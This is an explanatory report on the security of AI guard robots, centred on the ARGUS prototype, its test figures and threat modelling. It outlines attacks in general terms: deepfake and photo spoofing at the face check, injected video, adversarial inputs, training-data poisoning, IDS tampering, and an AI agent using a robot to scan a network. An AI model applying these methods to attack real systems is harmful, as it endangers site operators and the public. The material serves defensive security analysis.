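# Security of AI security robots: spoofed faces, adversarial inputs, software compromise and poor light

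## The parts of a security robot that also monitors the network

A security robot is a mobile machine, on wheels or four legs, that patrols a site with cameras and other sensors and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Most take over the repetitive part of a guard's job, following the fence at night, passing the doors and gates, and sending video to a control room. A hybrid security robot also monitors a computer network, using software that inspects the traffic between the building's computers and reports signs of a break-in.

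The argument for putting both jobs into one machine starts from attacks that use both routes. In the typical case, which opens Help Net Security's *Meet ARGUS, the robot built to catch hackers and physical intruders*, one person slips past a checkpoint while another scans the network. The guards may hear about the first event and the IT department about the second, and nobody puts the two together. Timofte, Dimian and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, describe a prototype that they built at the Ștefan cel Mare University of Suceava, in Romania, to close that gap. (The thermal patrol robot of the same name in SMP Robotics' *Serial security robot* is a different machine.)

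### Inside ARGUS

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) divides a robot's software into three layers. Perception turns sensor readings into information about the surroundings, navigation and planning use that information to choose a route, and control turns the route into motor commands. Most of a guard robot's security work happens in perception, where trained models, called perception models, turn sensor data into judgements such as "person", "knife" or "this is employee 14". The network monitor is outside these three layers. It has no part in moving the robot and would run just as well on a computer in a rack.

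ARGUS divides its work among several small computers. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, handles the video and face recognition. A ZimaBoard, a single-board server, runs Snort and Suricata side by side. Both are open-source intrusion detection systems (IDS), which inspect network traffic and raise alerts. An Arduino microcontroller reads the temperature, sound, touch and speed sensors. The chassis also carries an infrared camera, a motion sensor, ultrasonic sensors, a directional microphone and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. GPS and inertial sensors track the robot's position, though Timofte and colleagues say they did not fully validate the GPS part. Software groups the lidar's points to look for people standing still in a closed area, whom a motion sensor could easily miss. A module checks the microphone's audio for gunshots and screams.

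Each program runs in its own container, an isolated package that staff can update without touching the rest. The containers exchange information through a local web interface or through RabbitMQ, a message broker that passes messages between the robot's modules. One module puts a message in a queue, and another collects it when ready, so a slow module doesn't hold up a fast one. Camera streams, Snort alerts and calls to other ARGUS units all travel this way. This design places a great deal of trust in the broker, since a module acts on whatever arrives in its queue. Timofte and colleagues list encrypted communication channels as future work, along with secure boot, a check at start-up that nobody has altered the software, so the prototype's internal messages are presumably unencrypted.

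The system analyzes data locally, without an outside cloud service. It keeps images, alerts and incident records in private on-site storage, and staff view them in a web browser.

### A person at the door

People must be enrolled before ARGUS can recognise them, through a web form that takes their name, photograph and role. MediaPipe, a Google toolkit for analysing video, extracts the facial features from the photograph, and the system stores them in a central database. Anyone who controls the form or the database can therefore decide whom the robot lets in.

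Later the person walks up to a door. The camera's video goes through RabbitMQ to the processing module, where a face detector finds the face. The software then compares the face's landmarks, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, with those in the register. If the face matches an authorised person's, the system permits entry. Otherwise it logs an alert and notifies security staff, usually by email or SMS. Either way it keeps an image and the time. The system makes at least two attempts within a short period so that a passing shadow or a raised hand does not lock out an employee. After a failure it can also sound an alarm or call nearby units.

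MediaPipe's face detectors find faces but do not identify whose they are. In the model card (a maker's data sheet) for one of them, Bazarevsky and Kartynnik (2021) list the output as a rectangle around each face, six points on it, and a confidence score. They put surveillance and identity recognition "explicitly out of scope", along with faces more than about five metres away. Google's *Face Landmarker*, the documentation for the toolkit's landmark tool, lists facial filters and virtual avatars among its uses. ARGUS therefore identifies people using a comparison that Timofte and colleagues added themselves, and they do not say how it scores two faces or what score counts as a match. Dedicated recognition models learn which differences matter for identity from many photographs of each of many people. Comparing landmark positions involves no such training and is probably the weaker method.

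Face-matching software, whatever its method, gives each pair of faces a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold that somebody has set. The false accept rate is the share of strangers the system takes for an authorised person, and the false reject rate is the share of authorised people it fails to recognise.

Raising the matcher's threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more employees. Suppose 1,000 strangers and 1,000 employees try a door. At a threshold of 0.60, the matcher lets in 10 strangers (a false accept rate of 1 percent) and turns away 20 employees (a false reject rate of 2 percent). At 0.70, it lets in 1 stranger (0.1 percent) but turns away 80 employees (8 percent). The right threshold depends on the door, so a hospital would reasonably choose different ones for its front entrance and its drug store. A single accuracy figure doesn't show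 how a system balances the two errors.

A larger register makes false matches more likely, because the system compares a stranger at the door with every face in it. If each comparison had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, a stranger's chance of matching somebody in a register of 200 people would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Allowing repeated attempts also makes false matches more likely. If the door opened when either of two independent tries succeeded at the stricter setting above, the false reject rate would fall from 8 percent to 0.64 percent, while the false accept rate would double to about 0.2 percent. Real tries are not independent, because a scarf that spoils the first view will spoil the second, so the gain for employees would be smaller.

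### A suspicious packet

The other event begins on the network. Data travels in packets, each with a source address, a destination address and a port number at either end. The destination port tells the receiving computer which service the packet is for. An IDS compares packets with a list of rules. *GRIDAI* (2025), a paper on writing such rules with language models, includes a toy example for Suricata. The rule starts with an action, "alert", and the protocol that web pages use. The source and destination come next, both set here to any address and any port. The conditions follow in brackets. The packet must belong to an open connection and be on its way to the server, and the web address in the request must contain ".abc". The remaining fields are for the log and give a message, a category (attempted reconnaissance) and an identity number. The alert appears when all the conditions hold,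 so an IDS that works by rules recognises only what somebody has already described.

The monitor also detects attacks only in the traffic that reaches it. On most networks, traffic between two computers does not pass through a third, so someone has to arrange for the monitor to receive a copy. In the case study of *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026), the router that connects all the machines mirrors every packet to the monitoring software. When one machine scanned the others for services that would answer, the dashboard filled with alerts that all had the same source and mostly concerned two ports. Timofte and colleagues do not describe how the building's traffic gets to the ZimaBoard. On a robot that drives around, the monitor would miss most of the traffic on the cables unless a wireless link carried the copy to it.

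When a packet on the ZimaBoard matches a rule, Snort raises an alert with the time, protocol and priority. The system converts the alert to base64, a text encoding that provides no secrecy, and sends it through a dedicated RabbitMQ channel. A small custom program collects and formats the alert, applies the priority logic, and records the time, threat type and priority. The system stores low-priority incidents for later review and raises an alarm for serious ones. ARGUS can also link a network alert to a physical anomaly that occurs at about the same time. The published description includes no step in which the IDS blocks the packet.

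The example alert that Timofte and colleagues print is most likely a false alarm. Its label, "BAD-TRAFFIC same SRC/DST", means that the packet's source and destination are the same, and its priority is 2. But the recorded source is 0.0.0.0, port 68, and the destination is 255.255.255.255, port 67. An ordinary laptop or phone sends such a packet when it joins a network and asks for an address. The example shows that alerts get from Snort to the log, but not how well the rules distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

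### What can go wrong in a camera model

ARGUS looks for objects as well as faces. An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "knife" and a confidence score. ARGUS uses YOLOv8, from a popular family of fast detectors, which Timofte and colleagues trained on about 12,500 labelled images to find bladed weapons, suspicious objects and vehicles. Here too there is a threshold, and the software drops every entry that scores below it without raising an alarm. Someone could therefore carry a knife past the camera by getting its score below the threshold, without making the model mistake it for another object.

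When the detector reports a weapon, ARGUS checks who is carrying it and triggers an immediate safety alert if the carrier is unknown or unauthorised. Timofte and colleagues do not say what happens if the carrier is authorised in the register. If the response is milder, a stranger whom ARGUS mistakes for an employee weakens the weapon check as well as the door check.

An impostor can pass for an employee in two ways, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera a false face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. An injection attack feeds false images into the system behind the camera. In ARGUS, an obvious place to do this would be between the camera and the recognition module, where the video passes through RabbitMQ. Both attacks can use a deepfake, which is a synthetic image or video, made with a generative model,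 that reproduces a real person's face or voice. An attacker can play it on a tablet at the door or inject it into the video stream. A depth sensor beside the lens might expose the tablet, but it would not detect the injected video.

An adversarial input is designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Neupane and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which researchers subtly altered a roadside speed-limit sign. The camera system in Tesla cars misread the sign, and the cars sped up by 50 miles per hour, although nobody had touched their software. The same kind of weakness is a concern for any guard robot whose alarms depend on how a model interprets an image.

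Timofte and colleagues list spoofing, deepfakes and tampering with the settings of the intrusion detection system (IDS) among the risks to ARGUS. So far they address these risks through redundancy, with separate visual, audio and network channels and two IDS programs running in parallel. They leave specific defences against spoofing and deepfakes to later versions.

### Robotic guards at work in 2026

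The robots sold for guard work are simpler in this respect, and data centres are eager to buy them. Small (2026), in *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs for Security*, prices Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at $175,000 to $300,000. Vision 60, a similar robot from Ghost Robotics, starts at $165,000, and researchers have found security flaws in its software. A human guard costs about $150,000 a year. Boston Dynamics estimates that Spot pays for itself within two years, or within 18 months according to Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*; both figures come from the seller.

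Much of Spot's work is closer to maintenance than to guarding. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) lists industrial inspection, site mapping and construction monitoring among the tasks that data-centre customers want. Jacobs reports that Novva Data Centers uses several Spots at its site in West Jordan, Utah, to check equipment and find overheating power units. Vision 60 mostly patrols the outer perimeters of what its maker calls a "handful" of data centres.

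Other customers buy the service instead of the machine. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a five-year contract between Asylon Robotics and the guarding company Securitas to place 26 robotic systems at a US critical infrastructure organisation. That comes to about $131,000 per system per year, close to the price of the guard, but that price covers drones, customised Spots, software and human teams together. Asylon Robotics says it has completed more than 300,000 automated security missions.

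People still decide how to respond to what these robots detect. ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* describes an incident in December 2023, when one of Asylon's robots came upon a woman with bolt cutters at a utility yard in California. She threw rocks at it and tried to push it over. An operator watching the video alerted the guards on site, and she fled without the copper cable she had tried to take. According to The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*, the guard robot on trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus terminal has face recognition, but when it detects an unattended bag or a smoker, it alerts a controller. The controller decides whether to send someone. Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot* explains that Knightscope, an American maker of wheeled patrol robots, gives its clients live video and alarms through a browser.

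Knightscope also comes nearest to the hybrid design. Its robots can identify nearby smartphones by their network addresses, Digital Trends reported in an older interview, and the company can blacklist a particular phone. This detects which devices are nearby, but not what they are doing on the building's network. Buyers can misread brochures because the guard trade uses some terms differently. When Boston Dynamics writes of linking robots with "alarms or intrusion detection systems", it appears to mean the sensors on doors and windows. Some newer security products monitor the robot itself. VicOne sells software that checks a robot for signs of compromise, and California Robotics is building it into its four-legged robots and drones. None of these companies presents a network intrusion detection system such as Snort as part of its patrol robot, and the full hybrid remains mainly a research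 design.

Even an ordinary guard robot is a device on the network. It often needs to connect to the Wi-Fi, the lifts, the video system and the access control system. *Navigating Cybersecurity in the Age of AI/ML-Driven Security Robots and Connected Endpoints*, by the robot maker Cobalt AI, acknowledges that these connections create new entry points for attackers.

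## Judging the published test results of ARGUS

The figures on how well ARGUS works come from Timofte and colleagues, who built it. They tested the robot in a controlled setting that imitated the entrance to a secured area. Colour and infrared cameras filmed people who stood still or moved. The tests covered five scenarios: an authorised face, an unauthorised face, a weapon, a port scan (a search for services on a computer that respond to requests) and a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic until it stops responding. They report repeating each scenario ten times in one passage of the paper and five times in another.

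The camera tests also measured accuracy on larger sets of samples, presumably single images. The software got 92.7 percent of 500 face samples right and 89.3 percent of 450 weapon samples. Processing took about 180 milliseconds for a face and 240 for a weapon. In another test of the door check, with 500 samples of authorised people and 200 of unauthorised people, accuracy "exceeded 91%". The average delay before a network alert was 0.84 seconds.

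Accuracy fell by 7 to 10 percent when something hid part of the face or object, or when the light was poor. If that means percentage points, the face software's errors roughly double, from about 7 in 100 to between 14 and 17. The starting point for this drop is also unclear, because the text ties the headline figures to infrared-only images, partial occlusion, simulated fog and crowds, but the table of results lists only natural and artificial light. The 92.7 percent may be an average that already includes the hard cases, or the score in ordinary light.

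The July 2025 preprint of *ARGUS* has the same accuracy and error figures as the version published that October, but no sample sizes, repeats or margins of error. The published version is much easier to judge because it includes them. The preprint also calls the 92.7 percent figure "precision", while the published version calls it "accuracy". At a door, precision would be the share of admitted people who had a right to enter, while accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The two can differ widely, so changing the name but not the number suggests some looseness about what the tests measured.

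### The margin around 92.7 percent

A test on 500 samples gives only an estimate, whose uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95 percent interval. For a share p of n independent samples, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. For the faces, that is 1.96 × √(0.927 × 0.073/500) = 0.023, or 2.3 points, so the interval runs from 90.4 to 95.0 percent. Timofte and colleagues give ±2.5 points, which is close enough. The same formula gives ±2.9 points for the weapons.

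The formula assumes that the samples are independent, and the face samples may not be. The team does not say how many people appear in them. Suppose 50 people had ten images each, and the software tended to fail on the same people (a correlation of 0.5 between the results for one person's images). The 500 images would then carry about as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 91 independent ones, and the interval would widen to ±5.3 points.

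It is also not entirely clear where the test samples came from. The team used 500 local face samples to check that MediaPipe suited the site. If the 92.7 percent comes from those same samples, and the team also used them to choose its matching threshold, the figure overstates the system's performance. The team trained the weapon detector on 80 percent of a set of 12,500 images and used the other 20 percent for validation, but does not say whether the 450 test samples came from outside that set.

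The ±0.05-second margin on the alert delay applies to the average. With ten runs, it implies that a single run typically differed from the average by about 0.07 seconds, so a delay of under a second looks believable. But a guard needs minutes to reach a door, so a second more or less hardly matters. The number of port scans the monitor catches matters much more, but the team doesn't report it.

### Strangers let in and employees turned away

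Of the 700 access samples, 200 were strangers, so a door that let everybody in would be right 500 times, an accuracy of 71 percent. An accuracy of 91 percent leaves 63 errors, and if all of them were strangers let in, nearly a third of the strangers would have got through.

Timofte and colleagues give separate error rates for faces, a "false positive rate" of 3.2 percent and a "false negative rate" of 4.1 percent, but do not define "positive". It may mean a person whom the system accepts as authorised, so that a false positive is a stranger let in. In a security system it could equally mean an alarm, so that a false positive is an employee turned away.

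The error figures, 3.2 and 4.1 percent, are probably shares of all the samples rather than separate rates for strangers and employees. Together with the reported accuracy of 92.7 percent, they add up to exactly 100. If they were separate rates, accuracy on the same samples would have to lie between 95.9 and 96.8 percent, whatever the mix of strangers and employees. The weapon figures (89.3, 4.1 and 5.8 percent) add up to 99.2, so they fit shares of all the samples less neatly, but they fit separate rates much worse.

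The difference matters because strangers were a minority of the access samples. If the error figures cover all 700 samples, they translate as follows.

| Reading of the figures | Strangers let in, of 200 | Employees turned away, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of all samples; "positive" means accepted | about 22 (11%) | about 29 (5.7%) |
| Shares of all samples; "positive" means alarm | about 29 (14%) | about 22 (4.5%) |
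| True rates; "positive" means accepted | about 6 (3.2%) | about 21 (4.1%) |
| True rates; "positive" means alarm | about 8 (4.1%) | about 16 (3.2%) |

Depending on how the results are read, the door admits between about one stranger in thirty and one in seven. This range may not hold, because the 500 face samples could be a separate set. If all of them showed employees, a false positive could only mean mistaking one employee for another, and the 3.2 percent figure would not measure how often the door admits strangers.

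Suppose employees pass the door 400 times a day. At a false reject rate of 4.1 percent, ARGUS would wrongly stop employees about 16 times a day, and at 5.7 percent about 23 times. If these rates are for a single attempt, the second attempt that ARGUS allows would clear some of these employees. But if one real stranger came to the door each day, guards would still get many false alarms for every true one, and they would probably stop hurrying to respond.

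The weapon detector has a related problem, because its error rates are per image and guards need to know the rate per person. At 240 milliseconds an image, it can examine a visitor who is in view for five seconds about 20 times. If 4.1 percent of harmless images set it off, and each image were independent, about 57 percent of harmless visitors (1 − 0.959²⁰) would trigger an alarm. Successive images look much alike, so the real share would be lower, though probably still well above 4.1 percent. The detector would also have about 20 chances to spot a real knife, which is the benefit of using video.

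### Landmarks and learned identities

Much of the error at the door may come from comparing landmarks. Most current systems instead use a neural network to turn each face image into a list of numbers called an embedding. As IEEE's *Face Recognition* explains, training places embeddings of the same person close together and pushes those of different people apart. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) describes the well-known networks FaceNet, which produces 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace, which produces 512. The software then compares the distance between two embeddings with a threshold.

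MediaPipe's landmark tool, made for filters and avatars, returns 478 three-dimensional points and can add 52 scores for facial expression, according to Google's *Face landmark detection guide*. A smile moves the points around the mouth, but an identity check needs measurements that stay the same when someone smiles. The tool's confidence settings, 0.5 by default, concern whether a face is present, not whose it is.

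Face detection, the step before the comparison, has limits too. In the model card for one of MediaPipe's face detectors, Bazarevsky and Kartynnik report that the model was trained on more than 100,000 smartphone images. They warn that it is sensitive to a face's position, size and angle, and list entertainment and assistive technology as its main intended uses. A patrol robot sees people from its own height and distance, and it cannot match a face that the detector misses.

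Embeddings did best in a small direct comparison. *Faces* (Melnik, Akbulut and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's entry in an online competition, where the software had to find a given face, with some attributes changed, in a crowd of 100. A random guess succeeds 1 percent of the time. Comparing the distances between 68 landmarks, scaled by jaw width, succeeded 22 percent of the time. MediaPipe's landmarks, which the team grouped partly by hand, reached 50 percent, and embeddings from a ready-made library reached 78.8 percent. The faces were synthetic and the team put different amounts of work into each method, so the percentages do not carry over to a real door, but the ranking probably does.

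Facial landmarks do carry information about identity. *A One-Dimensional Deep Learning Model for Face Recognition Using 3D Facial Landmark Features* (Al Hammami, 2025) reports a neural network that was trained on 148 of MediaPipe's landmarks and reached 100 percent accuracy on two public collections of faces. Processing landmarks takes less computing power than processing full images, which matters on a Raspberry Pi. But Al Hammami's network learned which landmark patterns distinguish people, and nothing in the description of ARGUS suggests a similar training step. Accuracy at sorting images among known people also doesn't measure how often a system accepts someone it has never seen.

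Commercial face recognition does far better than ARGUS, at least on easier pictures. The US standards agency NIST tests algorithms on pairs of photographs. In a test with border-crossing photographs, an algorithm that ranked only 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08 percent of genuine matches at a setting that allows one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that a draft of NIST's guidelines raised the requirement for biometric sign-in from one false match in 1,000 to one in 10,000. NIST published the final guidelines, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, in July 2025.

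These rates are for a single comparison. Against a register of 200 people, a matcher that just met the one-in-10,000 requirement would let in about 2 percent of strangers, which is close to the most favourable reading of ARGUS's figures. A matcher with a rate of one in a million would let in about 0.02 percent. The team does not give the size of its register, so a fair comparison is impossible.

The ARGUS team could improve the matcher while keeping MediaPipe. Holikov, Donets and colleagues use MediaPipe to find the face and ArcFace to identify it, and they measure false accept and false reject rates at several thresholds. Similar measurements for ARGUS, along with the number of people enrolled, would settle most of the questions about its door check.

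### The comparison with other patrol robots

Timofte and colleagues compare ARGUS with three patrol robots from 2024 research papers. They list 88 percent accuracy on faces and a delay of 1.8 seconds for the first, 85 percent on objects at night and 2.1 seconds for the second, and 80 percent and 2.5 seconds for the third. For ARGUS they list 92.7 and 89.3 percent and a delay of under one second, and they conclude that it outperforms the others.

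The percentages come from different tasks, and detecting objects at night is probably harder than recognising faces at a lit entrance. The comparison also gives no sample sizes for the other robots. If the 88 percent came from 100 faces, its 95 percent interval would run from about 82 to 94 percent and would include ARGUS's result. The delays measure different things too. ARGUS's "under one second" is for network alerts, and none of the other three robots monitors a network. The closest figures for ARGUS would be its image processing times of 180 and 240 milliseconds, but these may leave out steps that the other robots' figures include.

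The comparison also leaves out commercial robots. In *Picard S5.2 Indoor*, SMP Robotics advertises face recognition at up to 50 metres as a standard feature of its patrol robots. It gives no error rate, but the distance is ten times the maximum recommended for the detector in the MediaPipe model card. ARGUS does differ from the three research robots in having an intrusion detection system on board. The prototype shows that a few small, inexpensive computers can analyse faces and weapons in a fraction of a second, run a network monitor alongside, and send the results through one message broker without any cloud service.

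### What the tests left out

None of the five scenarios combined a physical intrusion with a network attack, though the main argument for building ARGUS is that it links the two. Timofte and colleagues write that the link reduces false alarms, but they don't report how many false alarms occurred with and without it. They tested the microphone with recorded gunshots and screams and report that it helped in crowded or obstructed places, but they give no figures for this either.

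The results for the network monitor are also thin. Denial-of-service attacks are among the five scenarios, but the team acknowledges that hardware constraints kept it from fully validating GPS or the detection of these attacks. In the abstract, the team promises "minimal false positives" for intrusion detection, but the paper includes no count of false alerts, and ordinary traffic most likely triggered the one alert it shows. Help Net Security nevertheless reported that ARGUS was "keeping false positives low".

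The tests included no attempts to deceive the robot or take it over. The 200 unauthorised samples apparently showed only people who were not in the register, not photographs held up to the lens, masks or deepfakes. The team lists adversarial robustness among its performance criteria but reports no result for it, and describes no trial with adversarial inputs, poisoned training data or altered IDS settings. Even if attacks had been tested, ten repeats of each scenario would be too few to rule out one that works one time in ten.

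Timofte and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They present ARGUS as a way to protect a site and leave protection of the robot itself, including defences against tampering with its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), to future research. Yet they also conclude that their testing demonstrated "resilience against cyber-attacks". They simulated attacks to see whether ARGUS would detect them, not whether it would survive them.

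## Listing the points an attacker can reach and choosing what to test first

Before testing whether a robot would survive an attack, a tester needs to list the places where an outsider can feed something into it or change it, which together make up its attack surface. A threat model adds the potential attackers, and commonly lists their capabilities, resources and targets (*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, 2025). The University of York's *Cobots Threat Modelling*, guidance on robots that work beside people, divides threat modelling into six steps, starting with a diagram.

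### Drawing the diagram

The diagram has a box for each computer or program and an arrow for each flow of data. Dashed lines, called trust boundaries, separate areas that different people control. Every arrow that crosses a boundary is a possible entry point. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications, uses three such areas for four-legged robots: the operator, the communication link and the robot. Sabouri warns that a login check at one layer does not automatically protect the next. For example, a Wi-Fi password does not stop someone already on the network from contacting the message broker.

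The ROS 2 project, which makes widely used open-source robot software, counts outside systems as well as people as actors in its published threat model. For ARGUS, these would include the fixed cameras and drones whose video it can process, and the barrier gates that open automatically for authorised vehicles. A hybrid robot also has an input that an ordinary guard robot lacks, a copy of the building's network traffic. Snort and Suricata have to read hostile packets to do their job, so anyone who can send traffic past the monitor could reach a flaw in how they read it.

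The published description of ARGUS mentions no Bluetooth, charging dock or working mobile link, but commercial robots have them. SMP Robotics' *Argus S5.3 Autonomous Security Patrol Robot* advertises remote management over 4G or 5G, a connection to the customer's video system, and automatic docking. The table covers both kinds of robot.

| Channel | Who could reach it | What they gain | What the operator would notice |
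|---|---|---|---|
| Scene before the camera | Anyone in view | Entry under another name, or a weapon that raises no alarm | An ordinary log entry with an image |
| Camera link | Someone at the cable, the camera or the network that carries the video | Control over what the models receive | Frozen or repeated images, if staff compare cameras |
| Face register and web form | Enrolment staff, or anyone with their password | A lasting pass for a stranger | A new or altered record, if staff review them |
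| Training data | People who collect, label or supply images | A model that fails on a chosen object | Probably nothing until it fails |
| Message broker | Any program that can connect to it | False video, false alerts or missing alarms | An unknown connection, or a module that goes quiet |
| IDS rules | An administrator, or anyone who controls the ZimaBoard | No alert for a chosen attack | No alert when staff run a harmless test scan |
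| Wi-Fi | Anyone in radio range, perhaps from the street | A robot out of contact, or a place on its network | Dropped connections that look like poor reception |
| Bluetooth | Anyone nearby | On some robots, full control | Often nothing |
| Mobile link | Someone with a stolen remote login, or a jammer nearby | Remote control, or a robot out of contact | Logins at odd hours, or lost signal |
| Exposed ports | Any computer on the same network, including an infected office PC | Live video, commands or indoor maps | New connections in the firewall log |
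| Operator's tablet | A thief, a colleague or a malicious app | Everything the operator can do | A missing tablet, or movements nobody ordered |
| Maker's cloud | The maker's staff, or anyone who breaks into an account | Possibly every robot the customer owns | Steady outgoing traffic |
| Updates | Someone who controls the update server | Altered software that may survive a restart | A version number nobody approved |
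| Charging dock | Cleaners, contractors, night visitors | Time alone with the ports and buttons | A broken seal or a missed charge |

GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) records a flaw that let unauthorised people take indoor maps, one of the items in the table, from a mobile robot made by MiR.

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) simulates intruders who watch a team of patrol robots to find out where and when to get past them. ARGUS randomises its routes to counter this. But it also favours high-risk areas and recommends a new route when incidents repeat in one place, so someone could stage a few incidents at the east gate to draw the patrol away from the west one.

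Encryption only partly protects the camera link. ROS 2 has a security extension that authenticates modules and encrypts their messages. According to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), these guarantees begin only when a message enters the protected system, and they do not establish that the data match the physical world. The encrypted channels that the ARGUS team plans would have the same limit, so they could securely deliver a false image.

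Many of these attacks would be hard to spot unless staff prepare for them. An attacker can disconnect a robot by sending forged Wi-Fi messages, which looks like a dead spot to the operator. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) describes a setup in which a separate radio monitor raises an alert when such messages appear and each robot sends its logs to a central computer.

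Connections to the maker's cloud are easier to find. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, sent sensor data to two outside servers at 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. Together, that would be about 15 gigabytes a day, which anyone who logs outgoing traffic should see.

For updates, the main question is whether the robot checks that new software comes from the maker. Neupane and colleagues describe a Jeep Cherokee that lacked this check on one component. In 2015 hackers reprogrammed a chip through that component and could then send instructions to the steering and brakes. The maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

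### The robot as a target and as a way in

Most of the table covers attacks meant to make the robot miss an intruder, admit a stranger or stop working. An attacker may also use the robot to reach the systems it connects to. Cobalt AI warns that a hacked guard robot could compromise the access control system and let people into the building. It adds that lifts, cameras and door controllers often rely on being isolated, and have weak passwords or none to stop someone who gets inside.

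Cobalt AI's main advice is to give the robot as few rights as possible. The robot may read alarms but not change their settings, and may call a lift but not override it. It can work with badge numbers instead of names and email addresses. Cobalt AI also recommends putting the robot on a separate network, with a firewall that blocks every connection not on an approved list.

For a hybrid robot, this advice conflicts with the work of the network monitor, which has to see the traffic that the firewall blocks. As a reasonable compromise, the router could send its copy of the traffic over a one-way link, and the robot could send only alerts, to a single address. Someone who took over the robot could still read the copied traffic, which may be sensitive, but could not use the one-way link to attack the building's computers.

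An attacker can also use a hybrid robot to disguise network scans. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes an AI agent that used a G1 as a base to scan the internal network for vulnerable devices, and warns that such scans can pass for security audits. Staff might easily make that mistake with a robot whose job is network security. But the monitor in ARGUS, as described, only listens to traffic, so any scan from the robot's own address should raise an alarm. The alarm has to come from another device, because an attacker who controls the robot also controls its IDS.

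### STRIDE, applied to the message broker

STRIDE is an established threat-modelling method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something, and elevation of privilege means gaining rights one should not have. The tester takes one channel, such as the broker in ARGUS, and asks how each of the six could happen there.

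| Threat | What could happen at the broker | What to try on a test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A strange program sends video as if it were the camera | Connect an unregistered program and send a harmless image |
| Tampering | Someone lowers an alert's priority, so the system files it away for later review | Alter a test alert on the way and see whether the receiver rejects it |
| Repudiation | Nobody can prove which module reported a vehicle as authorised | Trace a test message to its sender from the logs alone |
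| Information disclosure | Someone reads camera images and alerts | Record the traffic and check whether it is readable |
| Denial of service | Junk messages hold up a real alarm | Time an alarm while the queue is full |
| Elevation of privilege | A module that should only read messages also sends them | Send a message from a read-only account |

Encryption alone would not stop a program with read access from sending commands. RTI's *Data Centric Threat Modeling with Surgical Robots* gives the example of a program that is allowed to read the commands for a surgical robot's arm. Because it holds the same key that the system uses to sign messages, it can also send properly signed shutdown commands. Each module in ARGUS therefore needs its own key, and separate rights to read and to send. Signatures also give only limited protection against repudiation. Timofte and colleagues say that ARGUS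 signs its reports digitally, but a signature shows only that nobody changed the report afterwards. If a false alert had already reached the log, the signed report would include it.

The threat model from ROS 2 also scores each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and adds up the scores. A forged message that opens a gate might score 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2, or 13 out of 15. Reading the camera images might score 12, because it does less immediate damage. A one-point difference depends on a single judgement, so the scores are mainly useful for separating urgent threats from minor ones. Low scores for exploitability also go out of date quickly. IOActive (2026), a security company, argues that attacking robots used to take some specialist knowledge but no longer does because of AI tools.

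### What the database of robot flaws can show

Testers can also use records of published flaws to set priorities. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed flaws, 897 (79 percent) can be attacked over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and only 8 require an attacker to touch the hardware.

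The database has 255 records of flaws in robots. An attacker on the network can exploit 167 of them (65 percent) without a login or any action from the user. Only 127 (50 percent) have a confirmed fix, against 90 percent for AI software. Because the 167 and the 128 without a confirmed fix add up to 295, at least 40 flaws must be in both groups. The operator has to block the route to these flaws rather than rely on an update.

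These are counts of published flaws, not of attacks. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in Universal Robots' factory robots rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. When it became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it. The counts also depend on where researchers looked. A maker that pays them for reports may have more records than a less careful competitor whose robots nobody has examined. The counts also don't show how many robots of each model are in use.

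The figure for fixes is a minimum, because a maker may have fixed a flaw without saying so clearly. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which presents an earlier project, notes that the CVE list, the standard public register of software flaws, contains no information on fixes or impact, so anyone compiling a database has to find that elsewhere. The figure of 81 robot flaws that could have serious physical effects is the community's own assessment. VicOne, which sells security software for robots, helped to build the database, and CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names researchers from a VicOne lab as organisers of the related Robotic Hacking Village. The company and its researchers have a commercial interest in the subject, though that does not make the counts wrong.

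For a guard robot, the main attacks missing from a database of software flaws are probably those made in front of the camera. The database is unlikely to list a face matcher that accepts a photograph, yet anyone who walks up to the door can try one without a login. A tester who relied on the database alone would leave the face check at the door until last.

### How many trials a test needs

Some checks need only one trial. A port that accepts commands without a password will usually keep doing so until someone changes the software or settings. But whether a photograph fools the camera can depend on the angle, the light and the person, so the tester has to repeat the attempt and estimate how often it works.

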